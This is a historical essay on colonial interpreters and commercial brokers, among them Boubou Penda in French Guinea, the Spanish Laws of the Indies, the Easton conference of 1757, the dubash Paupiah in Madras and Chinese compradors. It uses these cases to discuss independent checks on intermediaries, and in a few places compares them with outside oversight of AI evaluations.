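Noirot's reasons for reacting like this are unclear. Osborn finds it difficult to establish whether he profited from the exactions, ordered them or knew nothing about them, and witnesses disagreed. If he took a share, this was collusion in Tirole's sense. But he may have sincerely trusted a man he called "my son", in which case the villagers lost their goats without anyone having to bribe him.

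In 1900 Noirot became director of Native Affairs in Conakry, the most important post in the colony after the governor's, and Boubou moved with him. Noirot now oversaw the French commanders in every district, so the officials best placed to notice any abuse by Boubou answered to the man who protected him. Boubou was promoted in 1902, and the next year the two men received neighbouring plots of land outside Conakry.

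The governor's 1902 personnel report praised Noirot's zeal and "brilliant" achievements. The governor general of French West Africa, in Dakar, was less enthusiastic. He thought that Noirot's sympathy for the Peul, the Futa's main ethnic group, made him unjust to others, and that his ties to powerful chiefs compromised French policy. But neither superior seems to have asked about the interpreter. Guinea had little money and few French staff, and Noirot had given the government control of a large territory cheaply. The people at whose expense Boubou had built up his herds had no part in writing the personnel reports.

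### What changed in 1905

Antonin Frézouls, who reached Conakry in October 1904, was the first governor with no previous ties to the colony. He had run the customs service in Indochina and worked as a colonial inspector, according to newspaper reports collected in entreprises-coloniales.fr's *La Guinée sous le lieutenant-gouverneur Frézouls* (2024). The government in Dakar wanted uniform procedures across its colonies, and an inspector it sent in 1904 had already criticised Guinea's personal style of administration. Frézouls had been sent to replace the methods of Noirot's circle, to which he owed nothing.

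He also had evidence that did not depend on an interpreter. Whole villages in the Futa were abandoning their fields and driving their herds into British territory, and some areas around Timbo, the capital, had emptied completely. Chiefs travelled to Conakry to complain about Hubert, by then the resident. According to *La Politique coloniale* in September 1905, they told the government they would ask for land elsewhere if Hubert stayed.

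Frézouls removed the powerful men before he sent anyone to investigate. In January 1905 he demoted Noirot and ordered him on a long mission to the Upper Niger and the Liberian border. Noirot stalled for two months, arranged for Boubou to slip away to Senegal, and left in March. Hubert went to France on leave and learned there that the service had suspended him. Noirot had given a chief named Alfa Yaya the invented title "King of Labé". Frézouls invited Alfa Yaya to Conakry, then arrested and deported him.

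The investigators began with Hubert. They found that he had toured the countryside with an enormous retinue and made officials pay for ceremonies when his children were born. The press also reported accusations that he had executed several men without trial. The investigators then worked back from Hubert to Noirot and Boubou, and people who had kept quiet for years began to talk. Sending Noirot away had made it safer to accuse him, but every witness could also tell from it what the new governor wanted to hear. It therefore probably encouraged both honest testimony and false accusations.

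The authorities found Boubou in Senegal and brought him back. Frézouls told *Le Journal* in March 1906 that a magistrate had jailed Boubou on 25 August. Boubou died on 31 October, before he could answer the charges, reportedly of beriberi, a vitamin B1 deficiency. Osborn writes that he suffered from neglect and hunger in prison but still refused to testify against Noirot, who returned from his mission to learn that Boubou had been buried the day before. An earlier report in *Le Journal* said that the health service had advised against holding him there because of an epidemic. Frézouls replied that he had not known Boubou was ill and that the prison doctor was responsible.

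The inquiry collapsed for several reasons. An official who had given damaging evidence against Hubert withdrew it a few days later, saying his superiors had pressured him. In a parliamentary debate in November 1907, reported by *La Dépêche coloniale*, the deputy Camille Pelletan alleged that Frézouls had not forwarded the retraction. He added that the investigator had once served under the man he was investigating and had been forced to repay 1,800 francs after a blunder. The minister said the first inquiry was suspect because a document was missing and nobody had heard the accused. A second inspector had gone to Africa in 1906 to start again. The minister threatened to resign if the deputies ordered their own inquiry, and they voted 486 to 88 against giving the proposal priority.

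By then Frézouls had lost his post. The governor general had ordered him back to France in February 1906, after 16 months in Guinea, though he rejoined the colonial inspectorate the following year. Noirot returned to the service in Senegal and earned a letter of commendation. Hubert sued a newspaper for defamation and won the one franc he had asked for, after its manager did not try to prove the accusations. The African interpreter was the only one of the three colonial employees under investigation who died in custody.

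### A servant who spoke up

In a 1922 article that Osborn quotes, Camille Guy, who governed Guinea from 1910 to 1912, described an investigation in which he nearly committed a "monstrous" miscarriage of justice. His interpreter was falsifying the witnesses' statements. Guy learned this from his domestic servant and corrected the case. He advised French officials to learn the language of the people they governed.

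The servant gave Guy a second channel of information. He could evidently follow what the witnesses had said, and he could speak to Guy without going through the interpreter. Guy also had no reason to protect the interpreter, which was the biggest difference between the servant's position and Rauch's. But Guy got the warning by luck, since nobody had asked the servant to check the translation. We can't tell from Guy's account how often other servants noticed something and decided to say nothing.

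A second channel of information can itself become a monopoly. Like Guy's informant, Boubou had started as a domestic servant whom a French official listened to. If Guy had rewarded his informant by making him interpreter and had trusted him completely, he might have come to depend on him as Noirot did on Boubou.

Frézouls claimed to have a more regular method. He told *Le Journal* that, because people in Guinea spoke five or six languages, he always called in a second interpreter to check what the first had reported. This is sensible if the two interpreters are not friends, relatives or enemies. But in his own inquiry, Salifou, who testified about Boubou's gold, also translated the statements of other witnesses. Critics pointed out that Boubou and Noirot had frustrated Salifou's ambitions, so the investigators were relying on an interpreter with a grudge against the interpreter whose abuses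 they were examining.

Independent evidence may also fail to persuade anyone. Cashmore's review of *Intermediaries, Interpreters, And Clerks* describes a Nigerian case from 1946–48 in which nearly 200 people died and the authorities executed 77 men for murder. Usen Udo Usen, an interpreter and district clerk, had played a key part in convincing officials that a traditional cult was responsible. A new district officer had doubts and organised a leopard hunt, which persuaded him that leopards had done the killing. The colonial government quickly removed him. He may have been wrong, but he had tested the claim without relying on the clerk who made it.

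### How reliable is the case against Boubou?

The worst accusations date from 1905, when a hostile governor was collecting them. Bademba had lost his throne and blamed Boubou for it. The Futa's nobles resented taking orders from a man they regarded as a slave's descendant, and Bademba said that Satourou refused to marry someone of "base extraction". Osborn argues that newly arrived French officials saw trusted African employees as a threat to the racial and administrative order. Hubert, whose own conduct had helped empty the Futa, complained that Boubou and Noirot ate at the same table.

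Prejudice worked against African witnesses as well. In June 1906 *La Dépêche coloniale* cast doubt on the charges against Hubert and Noirot because the accusers were black people, whom it described as "so easy to influence". A colonial official could thus blame an African interpreter for an administration's abuses and dismiss the testimony of the Africans who had suffered them.

Some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. Sissoko and Rauch complained in 1898 and 1899, years before Frézouls arrived, so they cannot have been trying to please him. Baba Alimou's statement deserves some weight because it damaged his own claim to have become almamy legitimately. These sources support the charge that Boubou extorted goods and sold influence with impunity. We depend more heavily on the 1905 testimony for the size of his fortune and for the rape. That testimony may well be true, but Boubou died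 before he could answer it at a trial.

Other interpreters' abuses are less well documented. *The Invisibility of the African Interpreter* (Garane 2015) cites the historian Henri Brunschwig's finding that French administrators often preferred to hush up an interpreter's misconduct and move him to another post. Brunschwig named one interpreter who had trafficked in captives and another who had imposed taxes of his own. He also warned that almost all the documents came from the French side. The archive therefore probably omits many abuses that officials found embarrassing and many services to local people that officials never heard about. Garane also reports that Tamba M'bayo, a historian of Senegal's interpreters, considers their reputation for dishonesty "overblown".

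Boubou was unusually powerful, but Osborn (2003), in *'Circle of Iron'*, found other cases from the 1890s and early 1900s in which low-ranking African employees helped to shape colonial rule. They influenced what both officials and local people knew. M'bayo, in *Mediating a complex cultural matrix*, argues that Muslim interpreters in Senegal controlled much of the information that reached their own kin, which could affect how people judged the balance of power with the French. Villagers had as much difficulty as governors in checking what interpreters told them.

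### Clerks who shielded people

The Malian writer Amadou Hampâté Bâ saw how colonial subjects dealt with interpreters before he became a colonial clerk. When the French exiled his stepfather, a chief, his mother asked the interpreter Babilen Touré to persuade the French commandant to let her accompany her husband. Such requests required what Bâ called "the nocturnal thing", a discreet gift handed over after dark. As a boy, Bâ told the commandant he wanted to learn French so he could speak to him without an interpreter. Guy's advice to officials was likewise meant to let them speak to their subjects directly.

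Bâ's best-known book is about an interpreter who called himself Wangrin. In 1914, Wangrin was among a group of Africans and Europeans who profited from illegal exports of cattle taken from African herds. According to Bâ's memoirs, he also helped poor people through a famine that year, both directly and by getting them relief from the administration, and many survived only because of him. If both accounts are right, nobody could have classed Wangrin as simply an honest or a dishonest intermediary.

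The flattering account calls for caution because Wangrin was close to Bâ's uncle and had made the young Bâ promise to write his story. The publisher called the book a novel, but Bâ insisted that it was true. *L'interprète indigène en Afrique coloniale française* accepts it as a faithful record of what Wangrin told Bâ. Even so, Wangrin's version of his own career may be too kind to him, and Garane notes that the other interpreters in Bâ's memoirs are much less heroic.

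Another clerk in French West Africa, quoted by Cashmore, claimed that African employees could secretly "prevent certain ill-intentioned administrators" from achieving their goals. Such claims are hard to verify because the method depended on leaving no record. *Colonialism from the Middle* (Austen 2011) calls these clerks gatekeepers or brokers, "honest or not", between subject populations and outside power. Their own jobs could be insecure. Bâ's first official title described him as a temporary clerk whose post was "essentially precarious and revocable", which was a punishment for not finishing his colonial schooling.

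Parents who feared that a son would lose his faith at the French school could pay the interpreter and the schoolmaster to have him excused. The two men then gave the commandant a false reason why the boy could not attend. This was corrupt and favoured families who could pay, but the lie protected the child from a government that his parents had not chosen. An interpreter who always told the commandant the truth would have served the French better, but he could not have helped these families in this way. Someone inspecting an AI model for the public is in a different position, because the public is both the group they represent and the group that needs the truth.

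## Checks on interpreters in Spanish America and Pennsylvania

Boubou Penda could extort goods for years because only his patron could punish him. Spain had tried to prevent this kind of abuse in its American colonies more than three centuries earlier. Between 1529 and 1630, the Crown issued orders about the people who interpreted for its indigenous subjects, whom Spanish law called Indians. The Laws of the Indies, a code published in 1680, collected these orders as fourteen laws in Book II, Title 29. *Leyes de Indias* (2007) gives the full Spanish text.

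A 1583 order called interpreters "the instrument" through which courts gave justice to Indians. Few governors or judges could manage without an interpreter. Cunill (2015), in *Justicia e interpretación en sociedades plurilingües*, explains that the Crown required priests to learn indigenous languages but never required this of its administrators, because such a rule would have made it harder to give the posts to men from Spain.

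### What the laws tried to prevent

Ten of the fourteen laws date from 1563, and several of those repeat rules that Viceroy Antonio de Mendoza made for Mexico in 1548.

| Problem | Laws | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| False or partial translation | 2, 12 | An oath to hide and add nothing; a friend of the Indian may listen |
| Bribes and private trade | 3, 9, 10, 11, 14 | No gifts, contracts or partnerships; fixed fees and travel pay |
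| Private control of a case | 6, 7 | No hearing Indians outside court, drafting their petitions or acting as their agent |
| Absence and delay | 4, 5, 8 | Daily attendance; no leave without permission |
| Unsuitable appointments | 1, 13 | Honest, salaried interpreters; approval by the council or community |

Law 2 required interpreters to swear that they would translate clearly, favour neither side and take nothing beyond their set pay. Those who broke the oath committed perjury, owed damages, had to repay sevenfold whatever they had taken, and lost their office. Law 3 banned gifts from anyone who had a lawsuit or expected one, even food or drink that the interpreter had not asked for. The penalty was again sevenfold repayment. If that were the only penalty, a bribe would be unprofitable only when the chance of discovery was above about one in seven, so deterrence depended heavily on whether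 anyone was checking. The oldest law, from 1529, was harsher. An interpreter who took jewels, clothes or provisions from Indians while travelling among their towns would lose all their property and be banished.

Laws 6 and 7 required interpreters to bring Indians to the court without hearing them first. An interpreter who heard a complaint at home, wrote the petition and then translated the testimony could shape the whole case before a judge knew it existed. The fine was three pesos for a first offence and six for a second, and for a third the interpreter also lost the post. Three pesos was a small sum for an interpreter in Mexico City, whose official salary was 200 pesos a year. Interpreters who made good money from private clients were likely to worry only about dismissal.

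The salary came from court funds so that interpreters would not need to live off the people they served. They could also charge one or two tomines (eighths of a peso) per witness, depending on the number of questions. These fees did not depend on who won, but they gave interpreters a small financial interest in long cases with many witnesses.

### The friend and the council

Law 12 dates from 1537, before the oath. The Crown had heard that court interpreters invented or changed Indians' statements, and that many Indians had lost their cases as a result. It ordered judges to let any Indian who did not know Spanish bring a Christian friend to the hearing. The friend would check that the interpreter's version matched what the Indian had said. This applied whether the judge had summoned the Indian or the Indian had come to ask for something.

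The friend, whom the Indian chose, was a second source of information. An interpreter who altered testimony now risked being caught by a listener who did not depend on the court for a job. But the law set no penalty for a judge who kept the friend out, and it did not require anyone to record the friend's objections. The check also worked only if the friend knew both languages and was willing to contradict a court official in front of the judge. Cunill describes the friend as translating the Indian's requests, a larger role than the text of the law gives.

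The historians Caroline Cunill and Yanna Yannakakis describe no case in which a friend corrected an official interpreter under this law, but it may still have happened. In Cunill and Glave Testino's *Las lenguas indígenas en los tribunales de América Latina* (2019), a collection of historical studies, Cunill points out that court files name the interpreters but usually preserve only the Spanish version of what witnesses said. If a friend objected and the interpreter rephrased the answer, the file would show only the new answer. Without the original words, it was also hard for anyone to check a translation afterwards.

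Law 13, which Yannakakis dates to 1630, barred governors and magistrates from choosing interpreters alone. Governors had been appointing their own servants, including some who did not understand the language. Under the law, a candidate needed an examination, a vote and the approval of "the whole council, or community of the Indians". The Spanish wording could also allow approval by a Spanish town council, but Yannakakis takes it to mean the Indians' own councils. On this reading, the law made interpreters answerable to those councils and created a counterweight to the provincial magistrate.

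Law 13 also protected interpreters from removal without cause, so a governor could no longer lawfully dismiss one for translating an unwelcome complaint. This lowers q in the earlier inequality, the chance that an interpreter loses the post for being honest. In return, interpreters had to undergo a *residencia*, a judicial review of an official's conduct in office, at the same time as other local officials. An order of 1556 had already required officials to announce these reviews in a way that reached Indians, so that they could bring claims. But Cunill notes that testimony at a residencia also had to be translated. Indians with a complaint about one interpreter might have to make it through another, who could be a friend of the first.

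### Conquerors' families in Mexico City

The Audiencia of Mexico was the colony's high court and shared in its government. Cunill (2018), in *Un mosaico de lenguas*, identified the social origins of 22 of its sixteenth-century interpreters. Eighteen were conquistadors or their descendants, many of them with indigenous wives or mothers. The Crown had told viceroys to find posts for conquistadors who lacked or had lost an *encomienda*, a grant of tribute from an Indian town. Most of these interpreters therefore came from families with a claim to reward for conquering the Indians they interpreted for. Cunill suggests that this may have harmed the Indians' defence, since Indian interests usually conflicted with those of the colonial elite, but says the question needs a separate study.

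Interpreters often did not receive their fixed salary. In 1563 the interpreter Juan Gallego complained on behalf of himself and his colleagues that the treasury owed them many years' pay, and officials replied that they had no money to pay them. Four years later he wrote that the interpreters had received nothing for more than six years. Their salaries were supposed to come from court fines, but other claims on the fines could be paid first. The Crown recognised that badly paid interpreters caused problems and ordered the treasury to give their salaries priority.

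Many interpreters also held deputy magistracies worth 100 to 120 pesos a year, which would bring their official income to at least 300 pesos if everyone paid. The viceroy, the colony's most powerful official, handed out these posts, so perhaps a third of these interpreters' income, and the more reliable part in a bad year, depended on his favour. None of the fourteen laws stopped the government from buying an interpreter's loyalty in this way.

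Interpreters also profited from judges. Cunill, citing the historian Ethelia Ruiz Medrano, reports that in the early 1540s three interpreters received land grants near Mexico City in return for favouring the judge Lorenzo de Tejada, who was buying and exchanging land with Indians. After receiving the land, one of the three, Antonio Ortiz, accused Tejada before a royal inspector. Tejada defended himself by calling Ortiz a pagan and a bad Christian. As in French Guinea in 1905, someone who had gone along with a powerful man spoke against him when an outsider arrived to investigate.

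Interpreters in Mexico City faced residencias from the 1530s, long before Law 13 required them. The clearest recorded sanction came in 1586, when an inspection by Archbishop Pedro Moya de Contreras led to the suspension of three interpreters at once. This emptied the interpreters' office, but the court refilled it largely from the same families. Diego de León's son Luis took his place. Juan de Leiva died the next year, and his son Bernardino then received the post and kept it until 1624. The third interpreter, Juan de Riberol, was back at work by 1589.

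### Patronage and trade in Villa Alta

Yannakakis follows the careers of interpreters in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries in Villa Alta, a mountainous province in Oaxaca where about 30 Spanish families lived among some 40,000 Indians. The provincial magistrate, or *alcalde mayor*, served for five years and had usually paid a high price for the office. He recovered the money through the *repartimiento*, a system of forced trade in which he advanced cash to Indian officials and later collected cotton cloth and cochineal, a red dye. He needed interpreters to run this system, and they also ran their own versions of it.

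Joseph Ramos, the leading interpreter from 1685 to 1709, translated in 74 of the court's 116 criminal cases in those years. He had advanced 100 pesos to officials of the town of San Juan Yatzona, apparently for cloth. In 1695 the town split over the money, and one side complained that Ramos was writing the other side's petitions at his house "while being interpreter". This would have broken Laws 6, 7 and 9, but Yannakakis reports no punishment. Ramos seems to have been a good translator, fairly faithful to the Zapotec and Nahuatl originals. Town councils addressed him as "lord" when they wrote to him, and reminded him that they relied on him to make the magistrate understand them.

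A rival interpreter would have been a useful check, but families could control that check as well. In 1670 Pedro Dias, a Spanish resident in a dispute with the interpreter Nicolás de Vargas, told the court that he could find no one to help with his case because everybody in town who understood legal papers was related to Vargas. He may have been exaggerating, but two of Vargas's brothers and a brother-in-law held posts in the court, and all three could have passed as independent of one another on paper.

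The only two interpreters in Yannakakis's account who lost the right to work were Indian nobles from San Juan Yatzona. One of them, Nicolás de la Cruz, asked the Audiencia to confirm his appointment in 1697. It confirmed him but denied him a salary and barred him from taking fees from Indians, which left him hardly any lawful income from the post. In 1700 the councils of two towns complained that de la Cruz and the other man, Felipe de Santiago, stirred up lawsuits and took cotton cloth as payment for legal advice. The Audiencia banned both men from interpreting or acting as legal agents.

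The Indian interpreters had broken the law, but Spanish and mestizo interpreters did much the same and kept their posts. José Medina, a Spanish interpreter accused of overcharging Indians in the 1790s, only had to return the money, although the code prescribed a penalty of four to seven times the amount. Yannakakis attributes the difference partly to prejudice and partly to Indian communities expecting more of interpreters who belonged to them. The complaint against de la Cruz also arose during a struggle over elections in his home town, so his accusers may have had other reasons for wanting him removed.

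Long tenure also had dangers. After a rebellion in 1660, Indian officials from nearby Nexapa blamed the interpreter Bartolomé Ximénez more than the magistrates he worked for. They said he stayed on as magistrates changed, taught each new one what to collect from every town, and advised them to keep out merchants who sold goods more cheaply and paid more for cochineal. Yannakakis adds that accusing an interpreter may have been safer than accusing a Spanish judge. Still, if the charge was fair, protecting Ximénez from dismissal would have been bad for the Indians in Nexapa, unless a residencia removed him.

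### Interpreters of their own

Maya town councils in Yucatán objected to interpreters without waiting for the Crown to give them a say in appointments. In 1566 the council of an Indian district in Campeche had its own interpreter, Francisco Antonio, write to the king to complain about Juan González Vizcaíno, who interpreted for the governor. The councillors said that González Vizcaíno told the governor things they had not said and insulted them when they denied saying them.

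They had evidently noticed the mistranslation as it happened, which is what a friend was meant to do under Law 12. This did not help them at the time, because the governor trusted González Vizcaíno. They at least bypassed both men by sending their complaint in a letter through a different interpreter. Cunill found that González Vizcaíno had an encomienda but had never held an official appointment. Rules about oaths and salaries for court interpreters would hardly have affected him.

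An interpreter who worked for a community could get into serious trouble. Hernando Uz translated charges that residents of Tekax brought against their Maya governor, Pedro Xiu, in 1609 and 1610. When the town rebelled, the authorities accused Uz of instigating it. He answered that the Spanish version was in his handwriting but that he did not know who had written the Maya original. The court released him, but condemned three others to death and sentenced fourteen to 200 lashes and ten years of forced service. Uz's defence was that he had only translated. Many Indians also needed advice, but an interpreter who had openly given it to the townspeople would have had a much weaker defence.

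Law 7's ban on interpreters giving legal help could hurt the people it was meant to protect. The Crown suspended Yucatán's official defenders of Indians in 1586, and the interpreter Antonio Nieto said that he took up Maya litigants' cases until 1591, although his duty was only to translate. He made this claim while asking for a reward, but the litigants plausibly had no other legal help.

A community could also choose its interpreter dishonestly. In 1583 the lawyer opposing the Indians of Atuyaquillo in a land case complained that their interpreter did not know Mixtec, their language, and had changed his name to conceal this. The interpreter was the son of a court official, and the lawyer alleged that the Indians had paid father and son 140 pesos for their favour. If the lawyer was right, the Indians wanted influence at court more than an accurate translation, and only their opponent had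 a reason to expose the arrangement.

After independence, Oaxaca abolished the office of interpreter in its lower courts and let the parties choose their own, which was little help to people who could not find or pay for one. Yannakakis found litigants doing so in only two of 26 civil cases in Villa Alta between 1825 and 1830. In one of the two, an inheritance dispute, all three parties brought an interpreter. More often the judge translated. In an 1829 case, the judge Mateo Josef López declined to appoint an interpreter because he knew the language himself. He had been an interpreter under Spanish rule and was still involved in the repartimiento.

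### Teedyuscung's clerk

Teedyuscung, an indigenous Delaware leader, demanded his own written record of the peace talks at Easton, Pennsylvania, in July 1757. He had come with about 300 people to negotiate an end to a frontier war with the British colonies. Land was one of the Delawares' main grievances. In the Walking Purchase of 1737, the Penn family, who owned the colony, had claimed as much land as a man could walk in a day and a half, then sent fast walkers along a prepared route. The Huntington Library, which holds records of a later inquiry into the purchase, calls it fraudulent.

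Each party at Easton had an interpreter. The minutes for 28 July, in the Newberry Library's *Minutes of Conferences, Held with the Indians, at Easton* (2024), list Thomas McKee for the Crown, Conrad Weiser for the province and John Pumpshire for Teedyuscung. Pumpshire had a recognised place in the proceedings, which was more than Law 12 offered. Any of the three could notice if another mistranslated a speech. But the province kept the minutes, and in a dispute years later they would count for more than anyone's memory of what Pumpshire had said.

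Teedyuscung therefore had good reason to insist on a clerk as well. He chose Charles Thomson, master of the Quaker school in Philadelphia, and had Pumpshire call him to the table to take down the proceedings. In a letter in the Maryland State Archives' *Correspondence of Governor Sharpe*, one correspondent admitted to having opposed the clerk before giving way, and blamed "Partisans" for putting the idea into Teedyuscung's head. The same person promised to have the official minutes copied and sent to Maryland's governor, so someone who had tried to prevent a second record was also helping to circulate the official one.

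The complaint about partisans had some basis. Leading Quakers were political opponents of the Penns and had advised Teedyuscung. Thomson could serve both the Delawares and his own patrons only while they wanted the same thing. The other side had a sharper conflict of interest. A petition to the king reproduced by croton.news describes Governor William Denny as negotiating for both the province and the Penns, so he was supposed to make peace for the colonists while representing the landowners accused of fraud.

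It is unclear how far Thomson's notes differed from the official ones. The catalogue entry for the Huntington Library's *Governor William Denny's speech to Teedyuscung at the Easton Conference* describes surviving drafts of the council's minutes with corrections in several hands. Corrections are normal in a long negotiation and do not prove that anyone falsified the record, but they show that the official text passed through several people before it was final. There may not have been any of them who answered to the Delawares. Thomson also took the dispute beyond Pennsylvania with *An enquiry into the causes of the alienation*, published in London in 1759, which covered why the Delawares and Shawnees had turned against the British and how the colonies had tried to win them back.

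The conference produced a peace in August, and Denny authorised an inquiry into the Walking Purchase. We can't credit the clerk with either, because both sides wanted peace and Teedyuscung had accused the Penns of fraud the year before, when he had no clerk. In 1762 Teedyuscung withdrew the accusation at a hearing before Sir William Johnson, the Crown's agent for Indian affairs, and the Delawares did not get the land back. Thomson's presence made it harder to misreport what the Delawares had said, but he had no power over how the Crown responded.

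### Who could use the checks

Most of the fourteen laws restrained the interpreter and left enforcement to judges and governors, who often gained from the interpreter's conduct. An alcalde mayor who needed Ramos to collect cloth had little reason to fine him for writing petitions. The Crown could send an inspector, as it did in 1586, but years might pass between visits.

The people with the most to lose from a bad translation chose the friend, the councils' own interpreters and Teedyuscung's clerk, and could use them at once, whether or not an official wanted to know the truth. The councillors in Campeche could complain to the king without first persuading the governor that his interpreter was lying. By inference, the equivalent in AI oversight would be an observer whom the public's representatives choose and the company cannot dismiss, with a right to keep a separate copy of the raw test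 results. A stricter code of conduct for the evaluator would still leave the public relying on the evaluator's account.

Such checks still require the permission of someone powerful. Teedyuscung got a clerk over the other side's objections, probably because the colony badly wanted peace and he could have left the talks. An Indian litigant in Villa Alta had no comparable threat to make if the judge sent the friend away.

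## Commercial brokers and their guarantors in India and China

European merchants in Asia needed brokers as badly as Spanish judges needed interpreters, but the merchants mainly feared losing money. In China they eventually required a broker to provide a guarantor, a person with property who would pay if the broker cheated the firm or made an expensive mistake. The most notorious broker in Madras, the East India Company's chief port in southern India, relied on the governor's trust, which was more useful than a guarantor.

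### The dubashes of Madras

*Dubash* literally means a person of two languages. According to *Brokers and Heads of the Malabars in 18th-century Pondicherry* (Adams, 2020), the word first meant an interpreter and later also an agent who bought merchandise for Europeans. At Pondicherry, the French port south of Madras, a resident who appeared before the governing council usually spoke in Tamil. An interpreter repeated the words in Portuguese and a secretary wrote them down in French, so the record was two translations away from what the resident had said.

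Traders who had just arrived from Europe did not know what Indian cloth was worth or how local merchants did business. *The dubashes of Olde Madras* (Sundara Raj 2009) describes how dubashes profited from this. They told each side that the other would not offer a better price, and kept the difference between what the European paid and what the Indian merchant received. If a merchant would sell a bale for 80 pagodas (gold coins worth about eight shillings each) and an exporter would pay 100, the dubash could keep 20 without either feeling cheated. The European towns that banned brokers from trading on their own account were trying to prevent this kind of profit.

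Dubashes also found servants for new arrivals and lent them money. *The Dubashes of Madras* (Neild-Basu, 1984) cites a 1795 letter to a newspaper, signed "David Sanguine", about a young newcomer's financial troubles and his relationship with his dubash. Dubashes and Company employees could therefore depend on each other, and an employee who owed his dubash money was badly placed to investigate him.

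The Company gave some dubashes public duties. In 1679, when the town had twelve dubashes, it appointed a Head Dubash. It had him distribute boiled rice during the famines of 1686 and 1687. The Head Dubash also supervised the markets and regulated food prices in the governor's name. This power was open to abuse, and the Company once replaced a Head Dubash after public complaints. In 1716 a dismissed Chief Dubash named Krishna harassed the kinsman who succeeded him and supposedly bewitched him. The Company fined Krishna 500 pagodas and sentenced him to the pillory.

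Neild-Basu compares the dubashes with the banians, who did similar work in Calcutta, and argues that the economic and political structures of both towns made such intermediaries necessary. Many dubashes grew rich, and several had to defend themselves against charges of extortion or misuse of power. Pachaiyappa, one of the most famous, faced accusations of usury, but his estate later funded a large charitable trust. DT Next's *Colourful dubashes* describes the governor's dubash as the most powerful man in Black Town, the Indian quarter, and reports that people remembered dubashes more for public works such as temples than for living grandly.

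British officials often disliked the dubashes. Lionel Place, who collected the Company's revenue in the countryside around Madras, complained that its favourites had been "too long in the habit of ruling its subjects". Another writer wanted the whole group "entirely eradicated". This hostility makes individual cases harder to judge. When opponents accused the dubash Narayana Pillai of embezzling temple funds, it took a long investigation to establish that the charge was false and that the real quarrel was between two groups of Brahmans over temple rituals.

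### The government of Paupiah

Avadhanum Paupiah started as a customs clerk on six rupees a month. At the height of his career, people believed he owned 300,000 to 400,000 pagodas (roughly £120,000 to £160,000). He had become dubash to two brothers, John and Edward Hollond. John became governor in 1789, and Edward sat on the governing council and headed the Board of Revenue. Anyone with business for the governor learned to speak to Paupiah first. According to The Hindu, even the Nawab, the Indian ruler of the surrounding region, had to ask Paupiah's permission to see the governor. Indian residents called this period "the government of Paupiah".

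The case that ruined Paupiah began with a tax dispute. David Haliburton, a powerful member of the Board of Revenue, had introduced a collection method that brought the Company more money. Merchants and other residents appealed to the governor against it. Some leading merchants then bribed Paupiah to have the Board stop the method, but Haliburton blocked the change. Sundara Raj writes that Paupiah and the Hollonds then accused Haliburton of stirring up local people against the Company. Paupiah organised petitions to support the charge, and the Hollond brothers used them to remove Haliburton from the Board and send him to a minor post as paymaster at Chandragiri.

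Petitions had helped the Maya councillors in Campeche bypass an interpreter who misreported them, but Paupiah used petitions to support an accusation he had helped invent. They appeared to come from separate people with their own complaints, so an official who treated each one as independent evidence would have become more confident in a false accusation. A second channel of information is useful only if the intermediary does not control it too. An AI company or its evaluator could similarly collect favourable statements from users and outside experts, and a reader would need to know who had approached them and whether they could safely have refused.

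The Hollonds lost power for a different reason. In December 1789 Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, invaded Travancore, a kingdom the British had promised to defend. The Madras government disobeyed orders to treat this as a cause of war, so the governor general sent William Medows to take over in February 1790. That November the new government publicly invited people to testify under oath about corruption by the brothers and their dubash. As in French Guinea, a serious inquiry began only after the broker's patron lost power.

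In July 1792 Medows himself and three justices of the peace tried Paupiah, his brother and two other men for conspiring against Haliburton. The court convicted all four and sentenced them to prison, fines and an hour in the pillory. Paupiah got three years in prison, which he had far more reason to fear than his fine. Sundara Raj puts the fine at £2,000 (less than 2% of his supposed fortune), and The Hindu puts it at 1,000 rupees (less than 0.1%).

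The conviction was probably sound, since Paupiah's three co-defendants admitted their parts. But the judge had replaced the Hollonds, and the victim, Haliburton, published the case. *The trial of Avadaunum Paupiah Bramin* appeared in London in 1793 and opens with his address to the public. Paupiah also went to prison only for plotting against a senior Company official, and the verdict did nothing for anyone who had paid him for access to the governor. It is also unclear whether Haliburton was on the side of the Company's Indian subjects, since the merchants who bribed Paupiah were resisting a heavier tax that an upright official was trying to collect. John Hollond had already resigned, citing his health, and Edward lost his post, but according to The Hindu, it is unclear what the investigators concluded about them.

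After prison, Paupiah worked as dubash to the merchant Thomas Parry. He also claimed £1,376,432 from the Nawab's estate, using bonds that a commission found to be forged. He died in 1809 before he could stand trial. His chief enemy, the Nawab's official Reddy Rao, had a rival claim that was also forged. Two juries found Reddy Rao guilty, but the judge, who had invested in the forged bonds, refused both times to pass sentence.

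In the later eighteenth century the Company replaced many of the independent middlemen in the weaving villages of southern India with its own employees, called gumashtas. The middlemen had for centuries advanced money to weavers and delivered the finished cloth. *Nawabi Karnatak* (Wibulsilp 2019) reports that the weavers complained that they preferred the middlemen, who generally sympathised with their needs. After the change, cloth arrived late and its quality fell short, and some of the displaced middlemen worked secretly against the Company. The gumashtas were less accountable to the weavers because they depended on the Company's approval, whereas the middlemen had needed weavers who would deal with them again the next season.

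### The comprador's contract

In China foreign firms made their brokers employees too, but they also made them liable for losses. The First Opium War ended in 1842 with a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong and opened five Chinese ports to British trade, and other powers soon won similar rights. A foreign merchant in these treaty ports usually spoke no Chinese, and he could not judge the quality of the silver his customers paid in or tell which local banks were sound. So he hired a Chinese manager called a *comprador*. The word comes from the Portuguese for "buyer" and had earlier described the men who bought provisions for foreign ships and trading houses at Canton.

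The standard history of the compradors is Hao Yen-p'ing's *The Comprador in Nineteenth Century China* (1970). Kaori Abe's *Chinese Middlemen in Hong Kong's Colonial Economy* (2018) covers their counterparts in Hong Kong. Terms varied by firm, but the usual arrangement had four parts.

1. The comprador found one or more guarantors, often relatives, wealthy merchants or other compradors, who signed a bond promising to cover losses he caused.
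2. He might also deposit cash, shares or title deeds, which the firm could keep if he failed to pay.
3. He hired the Chinese staff, such as cashiers, clerks, warehousemen and porters, and made good anything they stole.
4. He introduced Chinese customers and local banks to the firm and vouched for them, so that he became liable if they did not pay.

Suppose the comprador introduced a merchant who bought cloth from the firm on credit for 10,000 taels of silver and went bankrupt after paying 4,000. The comprador would owe the firm the other 6,000. If the comprador fled, the firm could take his deposit of 2,500 and demand the remaining 3,500 from the guarantor. The firm would lose money only if the guarantor could not pay either.

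Firms paid their compradors a salary and usually a commission on the business they handled. Compradors could also take a cut from the Chinese merchants and staff who wanted their help, and earn interest on the firm's cash while they held it. Many traded on their own account, using what they had learned about prices at work. They therefore profited from both sides, as the dubashes did, but had to pay when certain deals went wrong.

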